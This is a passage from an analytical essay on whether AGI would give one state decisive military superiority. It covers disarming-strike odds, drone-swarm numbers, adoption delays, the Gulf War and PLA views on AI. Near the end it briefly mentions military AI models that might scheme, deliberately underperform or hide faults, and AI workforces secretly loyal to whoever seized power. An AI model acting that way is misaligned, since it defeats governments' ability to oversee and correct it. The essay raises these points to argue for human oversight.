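The 25 percent figure holds only if the attacker learns nothing about the launcher's position. If tyre tracks or fuel deliveries let it rule out ten shelters, its chance of a hit rises to 50 percent, and if it can rule out 15, a hit is certain. People are also bad at choosing randomly. Suppose the crews ignore the die and spend 60 percent of their time in the five shelters nearest the road. An attacker that notices this and strikes those five has a 60 percent chance of a hit, even if nobody leaks anything. AI is good at finding such patterns. A state that relies on random placement therefore has to use a real randomising device, hide the traces of every move, and move the launcher more often than the attacker can search.

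Fearon extends the point from coins and dice to complicated events. He doubts that an AGI could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, any more than it could predict next week's winning lottery numbers. It could estimate a probability, but an event that has never happened provides no past results to check the forecast against. Even if the AI's models were better than anything people could produce, its owner might be unable to tell whether they were better or badly misleading. A disarming strike would happen only once, whereas an air traffic system, though also very complex, runs every day, so engineers can find and correct its faults.

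This is also why Weisiger calls even the best available plan for 1940 a gamble. Suppose human generals can find a plan with a 50 percent chance of success and an AGI can find one with a 60 percent chance. Over 100 wars, the AGI's owner would win about ten more than a state with human generals, but it would still have a 40 percent chance of losing any single war.

Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots, especially when an army first uses it, because today's AI solves hard problems but fails unexpectedly at basic ones. Opponents would look for and exploit these failures. AI strategists can reply that a superintelligence would make few basic mistakes. But a state that wants to take advantage of a short lead would have to rely on a new system before its commanders had learned where it fails.

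In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman accepts that some things would stay unpredictable, and says that even an economy a trillion times larger might extend short-term weather forecasts by only a week or so. But he says his argument doesn't depend on foresight. Japan produces more than Singapore largely because it has many more people, and an economy with vast numbers of AI workers and robots could multiply its military output in the same way.

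This is a good answer to the shelter example. An attacker that cannot guess which of the 20 shelters holds the launcher could build enough warheads to strike them all. Hiding the launcher protects the defender only if the attacker cannot afford 20 warheads or if the defender can add shelters more cheaply than the attacker can add warheads.

### How reliable a disarming strike would have to be

If an attacker knows where ten nuclear weapons are and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60 percent (0.95^10), assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently. A 99 percent chance of destroying all ten would require about 99.9 percent reliability against each, and the required reliability rises with the size of the arsenal.

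| Number of targets | Chance of destroying all of them at 95 percent each | Reliability needed against each for a 99 percent chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 50 | 8 percent | 99.98 percent |
| 100 | 0.6 percent | 99.99 percent |

The attacker can fire twice at each target. If the two shots fail for unrelated reasons, such as separate missile malfunctions, each target has only a 0.25 percent chance of surviving, and the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 97.5 percent. But if the first shot missed because the attacker had wrong information, for example by mistaking a decoy for the target, a second shot at the same place will miss too.

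These figures hold only if the targets fail independently, which AI strategists have good reason to question. Suppose all ten launchers run the same software and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling it. Each launcher is as likely to fail as before, but now they fail together, so the chance of disabling all ten rises from 60 percent to 95 percent. A superintelligence might be especially good at finding such a shared weakness, because it could study every part of a rival's system and notice what the parts have in common.

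Pimpale gives the physical example of a large network of radar satellites. Under some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that these satellites can detect, and they could also look for mobile launchers on land. States keep both kinds of weapon partly so that no single discovery will expose them all, but such a network could expose both. Pimpale thinks the attacker would also need underwater drones to track the submarines once it had found them.

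A defender can reduce this danger by making its weapons less alike. The next table keeps the 95 percent chance but divides the ten launchers into equal groups, each with its own software and weakness.

| Separate weaknesses the attacker must exploit | Launchers in each group | Chance of disabling all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95 percent |
| 2 | 5 | 90 percent |
| 5 | 2 | 77 percent |
| 10 | 1 | 60 percent |

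Variety costs money and complicates maintenance, but a state can benefit from it without knowing which weakness its rival has found.

Relying on a single weakness is also dangerous for the attacker. On average, half a launcher survives whether the launchers fail together or separately. But if they fail together, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten survive and can retaliate, whereas if they fail separately, the chance that more than three survive is only about 1 in 1,000. The attacker would have to be sure that the weakness was real and that the defender had not quietly repaired it.

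Errors in the attacker's reasoning may matter more than any of these figures. Suppose an AI puts the chance of success at 99 percent, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that it has misunderstood the defender's system in a way that would ruin the strike. The true chance of success is then about 89 percent. This supports Lalwani's doubt, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that a president would trust such an AI enough to attack.

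Pimpale makes the attacker's task easier by imagining a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons. The attacker then has to search only for the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the defender's coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, while he estimates that the defender's leaders would need at least 15 to assess a warning and order retaliation.

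The defender's best response to this plan is to send out its launchers and submarines, as it already does in a crisis. This requires no new technology, and a superintelligence could not overcome it by inventing faster. A surprise attack would therefore depend mainly on keeping the preparations secret, and Pimpale warns that a single spy could reveal them. If the attacker instead prepared openly, hoping its rival would give in without a fight, the rival would start work on countermeasures. The attacker's advantage in research matters most in that case.

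### War when intelligence is no longer scarce

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that deception can defeat even a very intelligent opponent. He is also one of Zachary Burdette's six co-authors on *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND Corporation study of what would limit an army if human intelligence no longer constrained war. It examines four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

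ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their best-known example, in which 300 superb robotic fighters fight 950 cheaper and simpler ones. Each superb fighter is nine times as lethal as a cheap one, but the cheap ones win.

The result follows from the square law of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published his equations for combat during the First World War. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, a force with twice as many delivers twice as much fire and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. A force's fighting strength therefore equals the quality of each aircraft times the square of their number. The superb fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap ones have 950², or 902,500. The square root of the difference, about 304, is the number of cheap fighters still flying when the last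 superb one falls.

ScienceBlog describes the better fighters as killing nine aircraft for each one they lose. Under the square law, that ratio holds only while the two sides have equal numbers. In this battle, the better fighters begin by killing fewer than three for each one they lose, and they do worse as their numbers fall.

The cheap force might also cost less in total. According to ScienceBlog, the study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If each superb fighter cost as much as a J-20, the 950 cheap aircraft would cost about as much as 202 superb fighters, or two thirds of what the other side spent.

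The calculation is correct, but a small change reverses the result. The better fighters would win if they were slightly more than ten times as lethal instead of nine, or if the aircraft fought mostly in separate duels. In duels, strength grows in proportion to numbers, not to their square, and 9 × 300 is far more than 950. The researchers took the ninefold figure from the German Me 262 jet and the American P-51 Mustang of the Second World War. They think it is about the largest advantage anyone can expect over a sophisticated opponent.

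AI strategists would not accept a limit based on aircraft that people designed in the 1940s, but quality has to rise a long way to make up for numbers. Even if each of the 300 fighters were 100 times as lethal as a cheap one, about 3,000 cheap ones could match them. The example shows the risk of using an advantage to build a few excellent machines. It doesn't show that a leader would lose if, as Shulman expects, its AI gave it both better aircraft and more of them.

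The findings on hiding are less favourable to the side with the better AI. The researchers expect armies to use "fog of war machines", AI systems that would manage deception by coordinating decoys, moving troops when no satellite is overhead, sending false radio traffic and letting the enemy see some real forces at misleading moments. Geist believes that such deception is cheap and could lead even the smartest opponent to act against its own interests. Hendrycks and colleagues list the fog of war machine among the weapons an aggressor might build, but it suits a nuclear-armed defender better, because the defender only has to create doubt in an attacker who needs near-certainty to launch a disarming strike.

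ScienceBlog reports that the study expects neither a single AI general in command nor swarms that make all their own decisions. Front-line units and headquarters each have information the other lacks. AI can help both think, but some of that gap would remain.

The researchers think AI could eventually favour defenders in cyberwarfare. At present, an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of it. If AI writes programs with far fewer flaws, the attacker has less to find. But if an army uses one AI system to guard its whole network, an enemy who takes over that system could reach everything it protects.

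### Whether some problems are too hard for any computer

Geist's second argument comes from theoretical computer science. To find hidden weapons, an attacker has to combine readings from many sensors into one picture of what is where, a task known as sensor fusion. Suppose 20 similar trucks appear in three satellite images taken an hour apart, and an analyst wants to know which truck is which. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match them up. An efficient method exists for matching two images, but the general problem is NP-hard for three or more.

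A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which they write as P ≠ NP. Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that if P ≠ NP, no possible reasoner could have such a method. Cleverer shortcuts help with particular cases but do not change how hard the problem is in general. The investment firm Pebblebed similarly argues that limits can be proved from the definition of computational hardness, but not from any definition of "intelligence".

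According to Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Geist considers it certain that an AGI could not solve the sensor fusion problems of a disarming strike. Fearon calls this a stronger claim than his own, which is that AGI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces. Geist extended his approach with Alvin Moon in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which looks for limits on AGI in computational complexity and the laws of physics.

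His caution is justified, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found the best route through 85,900 points in a computer chip problem. An attacker only needs a method that works for the arrangement of trucks it faces, and that arrangement might be easy to solve. A defender can try to make it hard with decoys and unpredictable movement, but will seldom know whether it has succeeded.

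Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, makes a similar reply about intelligence in general. Even if each gain in intelligence required exponentially more computation, an AI would keep improving as long as it kept adding computation. It might only need to be better than its opponents. That would be enough to win an ordinary battle, but a disarming strike has to find nearly every weapon, no matter how poor the defender's computers are.

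Arguments from hardness also differ in reliability. A proven limit will hold against a superintelligence if the proof's assumptions hold, but a limit that people accept only because nobody has found a better method may fail, as the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 indicate. If a die roll decides where a launcher is hidden, its concealment depends on neither kind of limit, because a faster algorithm cannot supply the information the attacker lacks.

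### Costs, experiments and the choice of opponent

Pimpale thinks AI would change nuclear competition most by making weapons cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is unaffordable, because the attacker can always add missiles for less. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender could win the arms race. A rival without comparable AI would still pay the old price for its missiles, so continuing to adapt could bankrupt it.

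His example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold. Elsewhere in the article, he predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, so a defence that needed several interceptors for each missile would still cost more than the missiles.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would take more than automated design. Pimpale cites the accounts of two space launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development and another 21 to 22 percent to administration and sales. If AI eliminated all of this spending, 31 to 51 percent of the costs would remain, and the rest of the fall would have to come from production. Pimpale has some evidence that it could. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more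 than $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand, and most of the difference pays for design and testing.

The number of interceptors is another difficulty. Pimpale suggests that a superpower with AI could afford about 100,000 in orbit. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one area, and fewer of the faster missiles that other states have. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a successful first strike, but not a large arsenal that the attacker had failed to destroy.

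Experiments limit how quickly the leader can complete each round of adaptation. Pimpale acknowledges that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up research once it had to wait for people to carry out tests. If tests take up 40 percent of a project and AI reduces the other 60 percent to nothing, the project goes only two and a half times as fast. Better simulations could replace some tests, but the leader would then have to rely on barely tested weapons to protect its cities.

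*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees that superintelligence would change the old pattern of gradual adaptation, but doubts that the United States could disarm China. China could use its own AI industry to hide its forces, automate its factories and protect its leaders from manipulation. American leaders would then be too unsure of success to attack, giving China time to strengthen its deterrent. The essay is more pessimistic about Russia, which has almost no ability to compete in AI, and about nuclear states with small arsenals. It expects deterrence to give these countries time that they cannot use, until economic decline or new weapons overcome them.

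Fearon would answer that decoys, dispersal and printed codes do not require advanced AI. They would help Russia for as long as it could pay for them, perhaps for many years. A small nuclear state is more vulnerable, because its rival has fewer weapons to find and needs fewer interceptors for any that survive. The argument that superintelligence would out-adapt its opponents is therefore most convincing for countries that are already weak and least convincing for China, the rival that American advocates of racing most want to overtake.

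## Whether armed forces could absorb the new capability quickly

To out-adapt an opponent, a state has to invent weapons faster and also get each one to units that can use it before the opponent changes the defences it targets. The critics expect a lead in AI to lose much of its value at this second step, because faster design doesn't by itself speed up factories, training schools or ministries.

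### From a design to a working drone swarm

In the earlier example, a state has used AI to work out how to make drones fight together extremely well. More intelligence shortens the design step most. AI can write the control software, run millions of simulated battles and finish in weeks what might take human engineers a year.

Production is slower. AI can plan the assembly line, compare suppliers and catch mistakes in design drawings, but the factory still has to wait for machine tools, batteries, magnets and explosives. If a country makes too few of these, someone has to build more plants first.

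Testing takes time too. Simulations reveal many faults, but the drones must also fly in rain, through jamming and over unfamiliar ground. Some faults appear only after months in storage. AI can choose the most informative trials and, with enough drones and test ranges, run many of them at once.

The army then needs people who can operate and repair the swarm, and a doctrine, or shared understanding of how to fight with it. Artillery and air defence units have to learn to work with it and avoid shooting it down. AI tutors could speed up individual lessons, but units learn to work together mostly in joint exercises.

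CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall, who wrote that a military revolution happens "only when new concepts of operation develop", often along with new organisations. In CSET's example, the American and Japanese navies had advanced aircraft carriers before the Second World War, but the Americans gained a decisive advantage from the way they organised and used theirs.

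Finally, somebody has to decide whether the army or the air force will command the swarm, who will pay for it, and when its software may kill without a person's approval. AI can set out the options overnight, but ministers and generals may argue about them for months.

The figures below are invented, and they treat the steps as if each had to finish before the next began.

| Step | Months if people do the work | Months if AI does the thinking | Months if AI also runs robots and makes the decisions |
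|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Factories and materials | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Testing | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Training and doctrine | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Budgets, rules and command | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 34 | 12 |

In the earlier calculation, a rival needed 15 months to notice a fast programme and counter it. Here the rival would have 19 months to spare if AI only did the thinking, but would be three months too late if AI also ran the robots and made the decisions. The dispute about friction is therefore largely about how far a state would let AI replace people.

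Some weapons avoid most of these steps. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that AGI is an information technology and has a military effect only when someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. In a cyberattack, that hardware is the enemy's own power stations and pipelines, so the attacker needs no new factory. Friction is therefore a weaker objection to predictions about hacking than to those about billions of drones.

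### Why agreement is not a computation problem

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon distinguishes problems a computer can solve from problems of getting many people to change what they do. A new drug or vaccine may follow almost immediately when AI finds a promising molecule, but a new weapon takes effect only after many people with different goals and knowledge have changed their daily work.

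He cites two theorems about the limits of collective choice. Suppose three services must choose between a cheap drone, a jam-resistant one and a long-range one. The army ranks them in that order. The navy prefers the long-range drone, then the cheap one, then the jam-resistant one. The air force prefers the jam-resistant drone, then the long-range one, then the cheap one. If they vote on two drones at a time, the cheap drone beats the jam-resistant one, the jam-resistant one beats the long-range one, and the long-range one beats the cheap one, each by two votes to one. A faster computer would find this cycle sooner but could not remove it, because the cycle comes from the services' conflicting preferences.

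The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule combines people's rankings of three or more options. If it always gives a consistent result, follows unanimous preferences and compares any two options only by how people rank those two, it must make one person a dictator. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is, roughly, that any rule for choosing among three or more options will sometimes reward people for misstating their preferences, unless one person dictates the choice.

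The exception for dictators matters because armed forces are hierarchies. A defence minister can choose the cheap drone and order everyone to accept it, but will find it harder to get accurate information, since a factory manager may hide a delay and a colonel may exaggerate a unit's readiness. AI could help by checking deliveries, repair records and the results of exercises. The theorems rule out a perfect procedure, but armies adopt new weapons without one, so only experience can show how long adoption takes.

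### What happened with electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021) make the most detailed historical comparison, between AI and electricity, in *Engines of Power*. They classify both as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and bring their full benefits only when people change other technologies to suit them. They argue that such technologies change armed forces broadly, but only after a delay and partly through their effects on industry.

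Industry began to use electric generators in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more by giving each machine its own motor and reorganising the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919.

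Armed forces were slow as well. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority, because it let officials on land give orders to ships at sea. Even experts misjudged what electricity would do. Many expected electric death rays, and Bradley Fiske, a pioneer of electricity in the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

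Electricity also increased military power by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by its end. Ding and Dafoe attribute this increase to cheap and plentiful electricity. Armies backed by a strong electrical industry could use the technology best. Russia's forces pioneered radio jamming in 1904 and did much to promote electrification, but they depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russians' poor equipment and training allowed the Germans to intercept their messages, learn their marching orders and capture 100,000 men.

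Russia was poorer than Britain in general, which could also explain why it lagged. To test this, Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, which required a much narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 before the war, some as good as the best foreign ones. This suggests that the weakness of its electrical industry did particular harm, though the comparison covers only two countries.

If AI follows the same schedule as electricity, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe warn against generalising from a single case and note that AI, unlike electricity, can act autonomously. They also cite evidence that later general-purpose technologies raised productivity sooner.

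Electrification took decades partly because people had to invent new machines, redesign factories and train electricians. Advanced AI might do much of the equivalent work itself, and this difference in autonomy makes the 2050s a poor forecast for when armed forces could absorb superintelligence. Officers who expect to lose authority would still resist, at least while they have a say in the decision.

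Ding and Dafoe predict that a country with a strong AI industry would gain a military advantage slowly. They think the advantage may last, because the country can keep finding new military uses for AI while others struggle to absorb the first ones. Other scholars, by contrast, expected technologies driven by civilian companies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces.

### What the Gulf War shows about a technological lead

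In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can be decisive. He notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 people, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. He attributes the victory to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

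In *The Perfect Enemy*, the political scientist John Mueller objects that American analysts often explain a war without considering the enemy. His example is the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, who attributed the victory to technology, training, good troops and Saudi hospitality but did not mention the Iraqis.

Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that technology and Iraqi weakness together explain why fewer than one coalition soldier in 3,000 died, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory. US Marines in 1960s tanks without thermal sights lost fewer tanks than the US Army did with its modern ones, so technology alone can't explain the low losses. Iraqi weakness isn't a sufficient explanation either, because at least 600 Iraqi tanks fought back, and earlier armies had suffered much heavier losses when defeating equally poor opponents.

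Biddle's best evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, an American cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The regiment destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost only one to Iraqi fire. Researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the US Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA reconstructed the battle minute by minute. The institute and the army then ran computer simulations of it, changing a few conditions each time.

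The simulations varied two Iraqi errors and two American advantages. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand instead of digging them in, and the heaps revealed the tanks' positions without stopping American shells. Iraqi forward posts also gave no warning, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the attack began. The researchers could remove the Americans' thermal sights, which work through darkness and dust, or their control of the air, which had made Iraqi crews afraid to stay in their tanks.

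| American side | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the battle | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in the battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
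| Full technology, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither error, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Iraqi tanks below ground level stayed out of sight until the Americans came close, so the Americans couldn't use the long range of their thermal sights to find targets.

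The strung-out formation, typical of a poorly trained unit, is the most relevant to how quickly armed forces could absorb a new capability. The Americans had the same tanks and the enemy made the same mistakes, but the Americans lost more than ten times as many vehicles. A government that rushed AI-designed weapons to units that had not learned to use them could also suffer much higher losses.

These results come from a model of a single battle. Critics also disputed Biddle's explanation. Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill alone would have been enough for a one-sided victory. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Press had tried to explain why the victory was one-sided, which was easier than explaining why the coalition's loss rate was the lowest on record. He doubted that Press had succeeded even at that. He also stressed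 that the simulated Iraqis fought as well as Americans except for the errors under study, so real Iraqi troops would have needed to improve enormously to do as much damage as they did in the simulation.

Aschenbrenner can accept much of this. Biddle shows that the coalition would have suffered far more casualties against better soldiers, not that it would have lost the war. He also found that better technology makes each mistake more damaging. A single remaining error was enough to defeat the defenders when they faced the full American technology. A superintelligence might raise the level of skill needed to survive until no human defence could meet it, while coaching its own side to avoid mistakes.

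But the war only weakly supports the claim that a short lead in AI would bring victory with few losses. The coalition needed a large technological lead, highly trained crews and an opponent who made serious mistakes. China or Russia might make fewer mistakes, and both could use less advanced AI to check their positions and warning systems.

### What Chinese and American officers say about AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to match or surpass the US military by mid-century. Their plan depends on "intelligentization", their term for building AI into weapons, planning and command. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025.

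The Chinese authors write mostly about using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. They also describe serious obstacles, including that the PLA has too little data from real operations, especially under water and in complex air combat, and that many officers do not understand AI well enough to use it. An article in the *PLA Daily* compares AI to a violin, whose sound depends on the player. The PLA already has a phrase, the "five incapables", for commanders who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or making their own decisions.

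Other writers worry that AI would create new weaknesses. An enemy could hide a backdoor in the software or feed it false signals. Commanders might end up in an "information cocoon", seeing only what the system has selected for them, or might miss its mistakes because they are unlike the ones a person would make.

Wang and colleagues found reports in public Chinese sources of military units in several regions using AI to manage supplies. For drone swarms like the one in the example, they found concepts but no evidence of use by mid-2025. They also note that in the war in Ukraine, people still operate most drones by hand, without coordination between the drones.

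Some of the organizational changes came faster. China created an Information Support Force in April 2024 to run military networks, and announced a university for it 14 months later. In September 2025 it displayed unmanned forces at a parade, though a parade is little evidence of whether units could use them in battle.

The study covers only what China chose to publish. Secret programmes may be further ahead, and authors may have left out embarrassing failures. Journal articles are better evidence of what researchers are studying than of what soldiers can do. AI has also improved a great deal since July 2025.

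More capable AI would help with some of these obstacles more than others. It could learn from less data and generate realistic artificial examples, but those examples would be only as good as its knowledge of the real ocean or battlefield. It could make up for poorly trained officers by doing more of their work, but this would make backdoors and deception more dangerous.

The evidence from the United States is more general. The introduction to the second edition of Modern War Journal (2026), a US Army journal, warns that "Technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability" and calls the demands of integrating people and machines a "warfighting" requirement. American officers evidently share some of the Chinese concerns, but the warning does not measure how quickly units are adopting AI. These sources do not establish that either country will absorb AI faster.

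### AI staff officers and factories that build themselves

AI strategists can reply that these officers are describing tools for people, whereas AGI would take over those people's jobs. A human staff officer needs years of education and then moves to another post, but a state could copy an AI staff officer thousands of times, and every copy would start with the same knowledge. All of them could adopt a change in doctrine within a day. They would not favor the army or the navy in budget disputes, or hide delays to protect a career, unless their training gave them a reason to.

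In *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?*, the think tank RethinkX extends this idea to robots, arguing that a robotic workforce could switch to military roles in an afternoon, with no recruitment or boot camp. The software might change that fast, but a warehouse robot would still lack armour, weapons and a radio that resists jamming. It would be more useful for carrying supplies than for combat. Copying would also spread faults from one AI officer to all the others at once.

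The strategists argue that an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots, could make up for the shortage of factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this to start after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly.

*The Industrial Explosion* divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it better, which the paper suggests could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and factories become fully automatic. Nanotechnology, which would build things at the scale of molecules, might follow.

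The world's robot population most recently took six years to double. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that robots able to build copies of themselves could double in number in about a year using today's physical technology, if AI did all the thinking. Each later doubling would then take less time as the robots improved.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure with a different method. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast the economy could reproduce its own equipment if human labour were no longer a limit. Physical output would then double about once a year instead of every few decades. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about the estimate, this holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

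Both methods give reasons to doubt that today's factories set a permanent limit. But nobody has run an economy without human labour, and the tables describe an economy in which people fix many small problems that are never recorded as purchases. Aschenbrenner is more cautious and considers growth in the tens of percent a year plausible. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months.

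Even if output doubles every year, a short lead is not decisive. If two countries of equal size grow at that rate and one starts six months earlier, it has about 41 percent more output than the other. A two-year lead gives it four times as much, but that advantage takes years to build up.

China and the United States might not start out equal, either. According to Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American ones 32,200. In 2025, Chinese firms had almost 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots. If China began with nine times as many robots and both countries doubled their stock every year, the United States would have to start doubling more than three years earlier to match it.

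Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that an authoritarian country loses the race to AGI but wins the race to industrial dominance. The strategists' answer to the problem of friction could therefore favour a country other than the first to build superintelligence.

### What a government gives up when it removes people

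In the hypothetical timetable, the swarm is ready after 12 months only if AI takes over budgets, rules and command as well as the technical work. But a government controls its armed forces through the people who do these jobs. Officials who delay payments and officers who refuse orders slow programmes down, but they can also stop bad ones.

Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator could control a robotic army and police force programmed for perfect obedience, and would no longer have to fear coups or popular rebellions. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon cites a 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar on how this kind of AI could also help someone seize power. The leader of an AI project, a head of state or a group of officers might build an AI workforce that was secretly loyal to them. The country would then have an extremely capable army that its lawful government did not control.

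The AI might also act in ways nobody intended. Dumbacher warns that military tests will have to allow for advanced models that scheme or deliberately perform below their ability, and that operators tend to trust automated systems too much. Fearon's problem of private information would then recur, with an AI system, rather than a factory manager, hiding the problem. Rivalry between the army and the navy wastes time, but it also gives each a reason to expose the other's failures, and copies of the same model might have no such reason.

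Wang and colleagues raise a related difficulty, citing Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, who argues that AI cannot take responsibility for its actions, so its users need clear rules about who is accountable. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* accepts that existential risks would remain even for the winner of the race.

Human soldiers mutiny, desert and misunderstand their orders, so a government with AI that reliably obeyed it would have more control over its forces than governments have now. Delegating to AI would weaken a state's command only if the AI might disobey or the wrong person gave the orders. However, most AI strategists think the problem of controlling superintelligence is unsolved, and a government in a hurry would have less time to solve it.

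A government could also delegate selectively. It would risk less by letting AI schedule production and deliver spare parts than by letting it decide when to attack. In the invented timetable, a state that automated everything except budgets, rules and command would need 20 months, so it would gain no advantage over a rival that was ready after 15. If the state rushed those decisions through in three months instead of nine, it would finish after 14 months and have a one-month advantage.

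Governments that consult few people could cut these delays most easily, but they would also have the fewest people able to notice if the AI stopped following orders.

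## Whether military superiority would bring political results

Even if the drone swarm reaches the army in time and destroys the neighbour's forces, the attacker does not control the province until its inhabitants obey and the neighbour stops trying to take it back. Strong states have often won their battles without getting what they fought for, though AI strategists seem to expect an overwhelming military advantage to secure the political result as well.

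### Why winning battles may not be enough

An army can destroy a tank without the crew's cooperation, but only the rival can decide to sign a treaty, give up a weapons programme or accept a new ruler. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an August 2026 analysis, draws on US Air Force doctrine to explain why forcing such a decision is harder than deterring an attack. The opponent has to reverse what it is already doing, and it can choose to endure the damage instead.

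How much damage a country will endure depends on what is at stake for it, and the stakes are often unequal. A great power that intervenes far from home usually fights a limited war, while its opponent may be fighting to survive. *Miscellanea* (2026), an essay on the war in Iran, argues that Iran is very big but not very important to the United States as long as the region's main trade routes stay open. It concludes that no president could justify to voters what it would take to change Iran's government permanently.

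Unequal stakes can decide a war. Suppose the attacker values its aim at $100 billion, the war costs it $20 billion a year, and the defender is willing to fight for 30 years. The attacker will give up after five years even if it wins every battle, so the defender only has to survive until then.

Governing conquered land takes even more cooperation. An occupier needs people to staff government offices, pay taxes and report attacks on its soldiers. Unless enough of the population accepts the new government, the occupier has to force people to obey for as long as it stays.

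### Wrestling matches and auctions

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons make unequal stakes matter even more. He compares intense conflict between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which a wrestler with more size, strength and skill can win even if he cares less about winning. A crisis between two nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. A state losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, so the side that cares more may prevail over the side with the better army.

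Fearon's main example is North Korea. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, but this has given it no noticeable ability to make Kim Jong Un stop developing his own. Fearon thinks Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than the United States, China or South Korea cares about removing him.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war, the United States would gain 20 by removing Kim, and Kim would lose 800 if he lost power. The United States should back down once the risk of nuclear war passes 2 percent (20 divided by 1,000), while Kim should hold out until it reaches 80 percent. The calculation does not include the size of the American economy or the quality of the American army.

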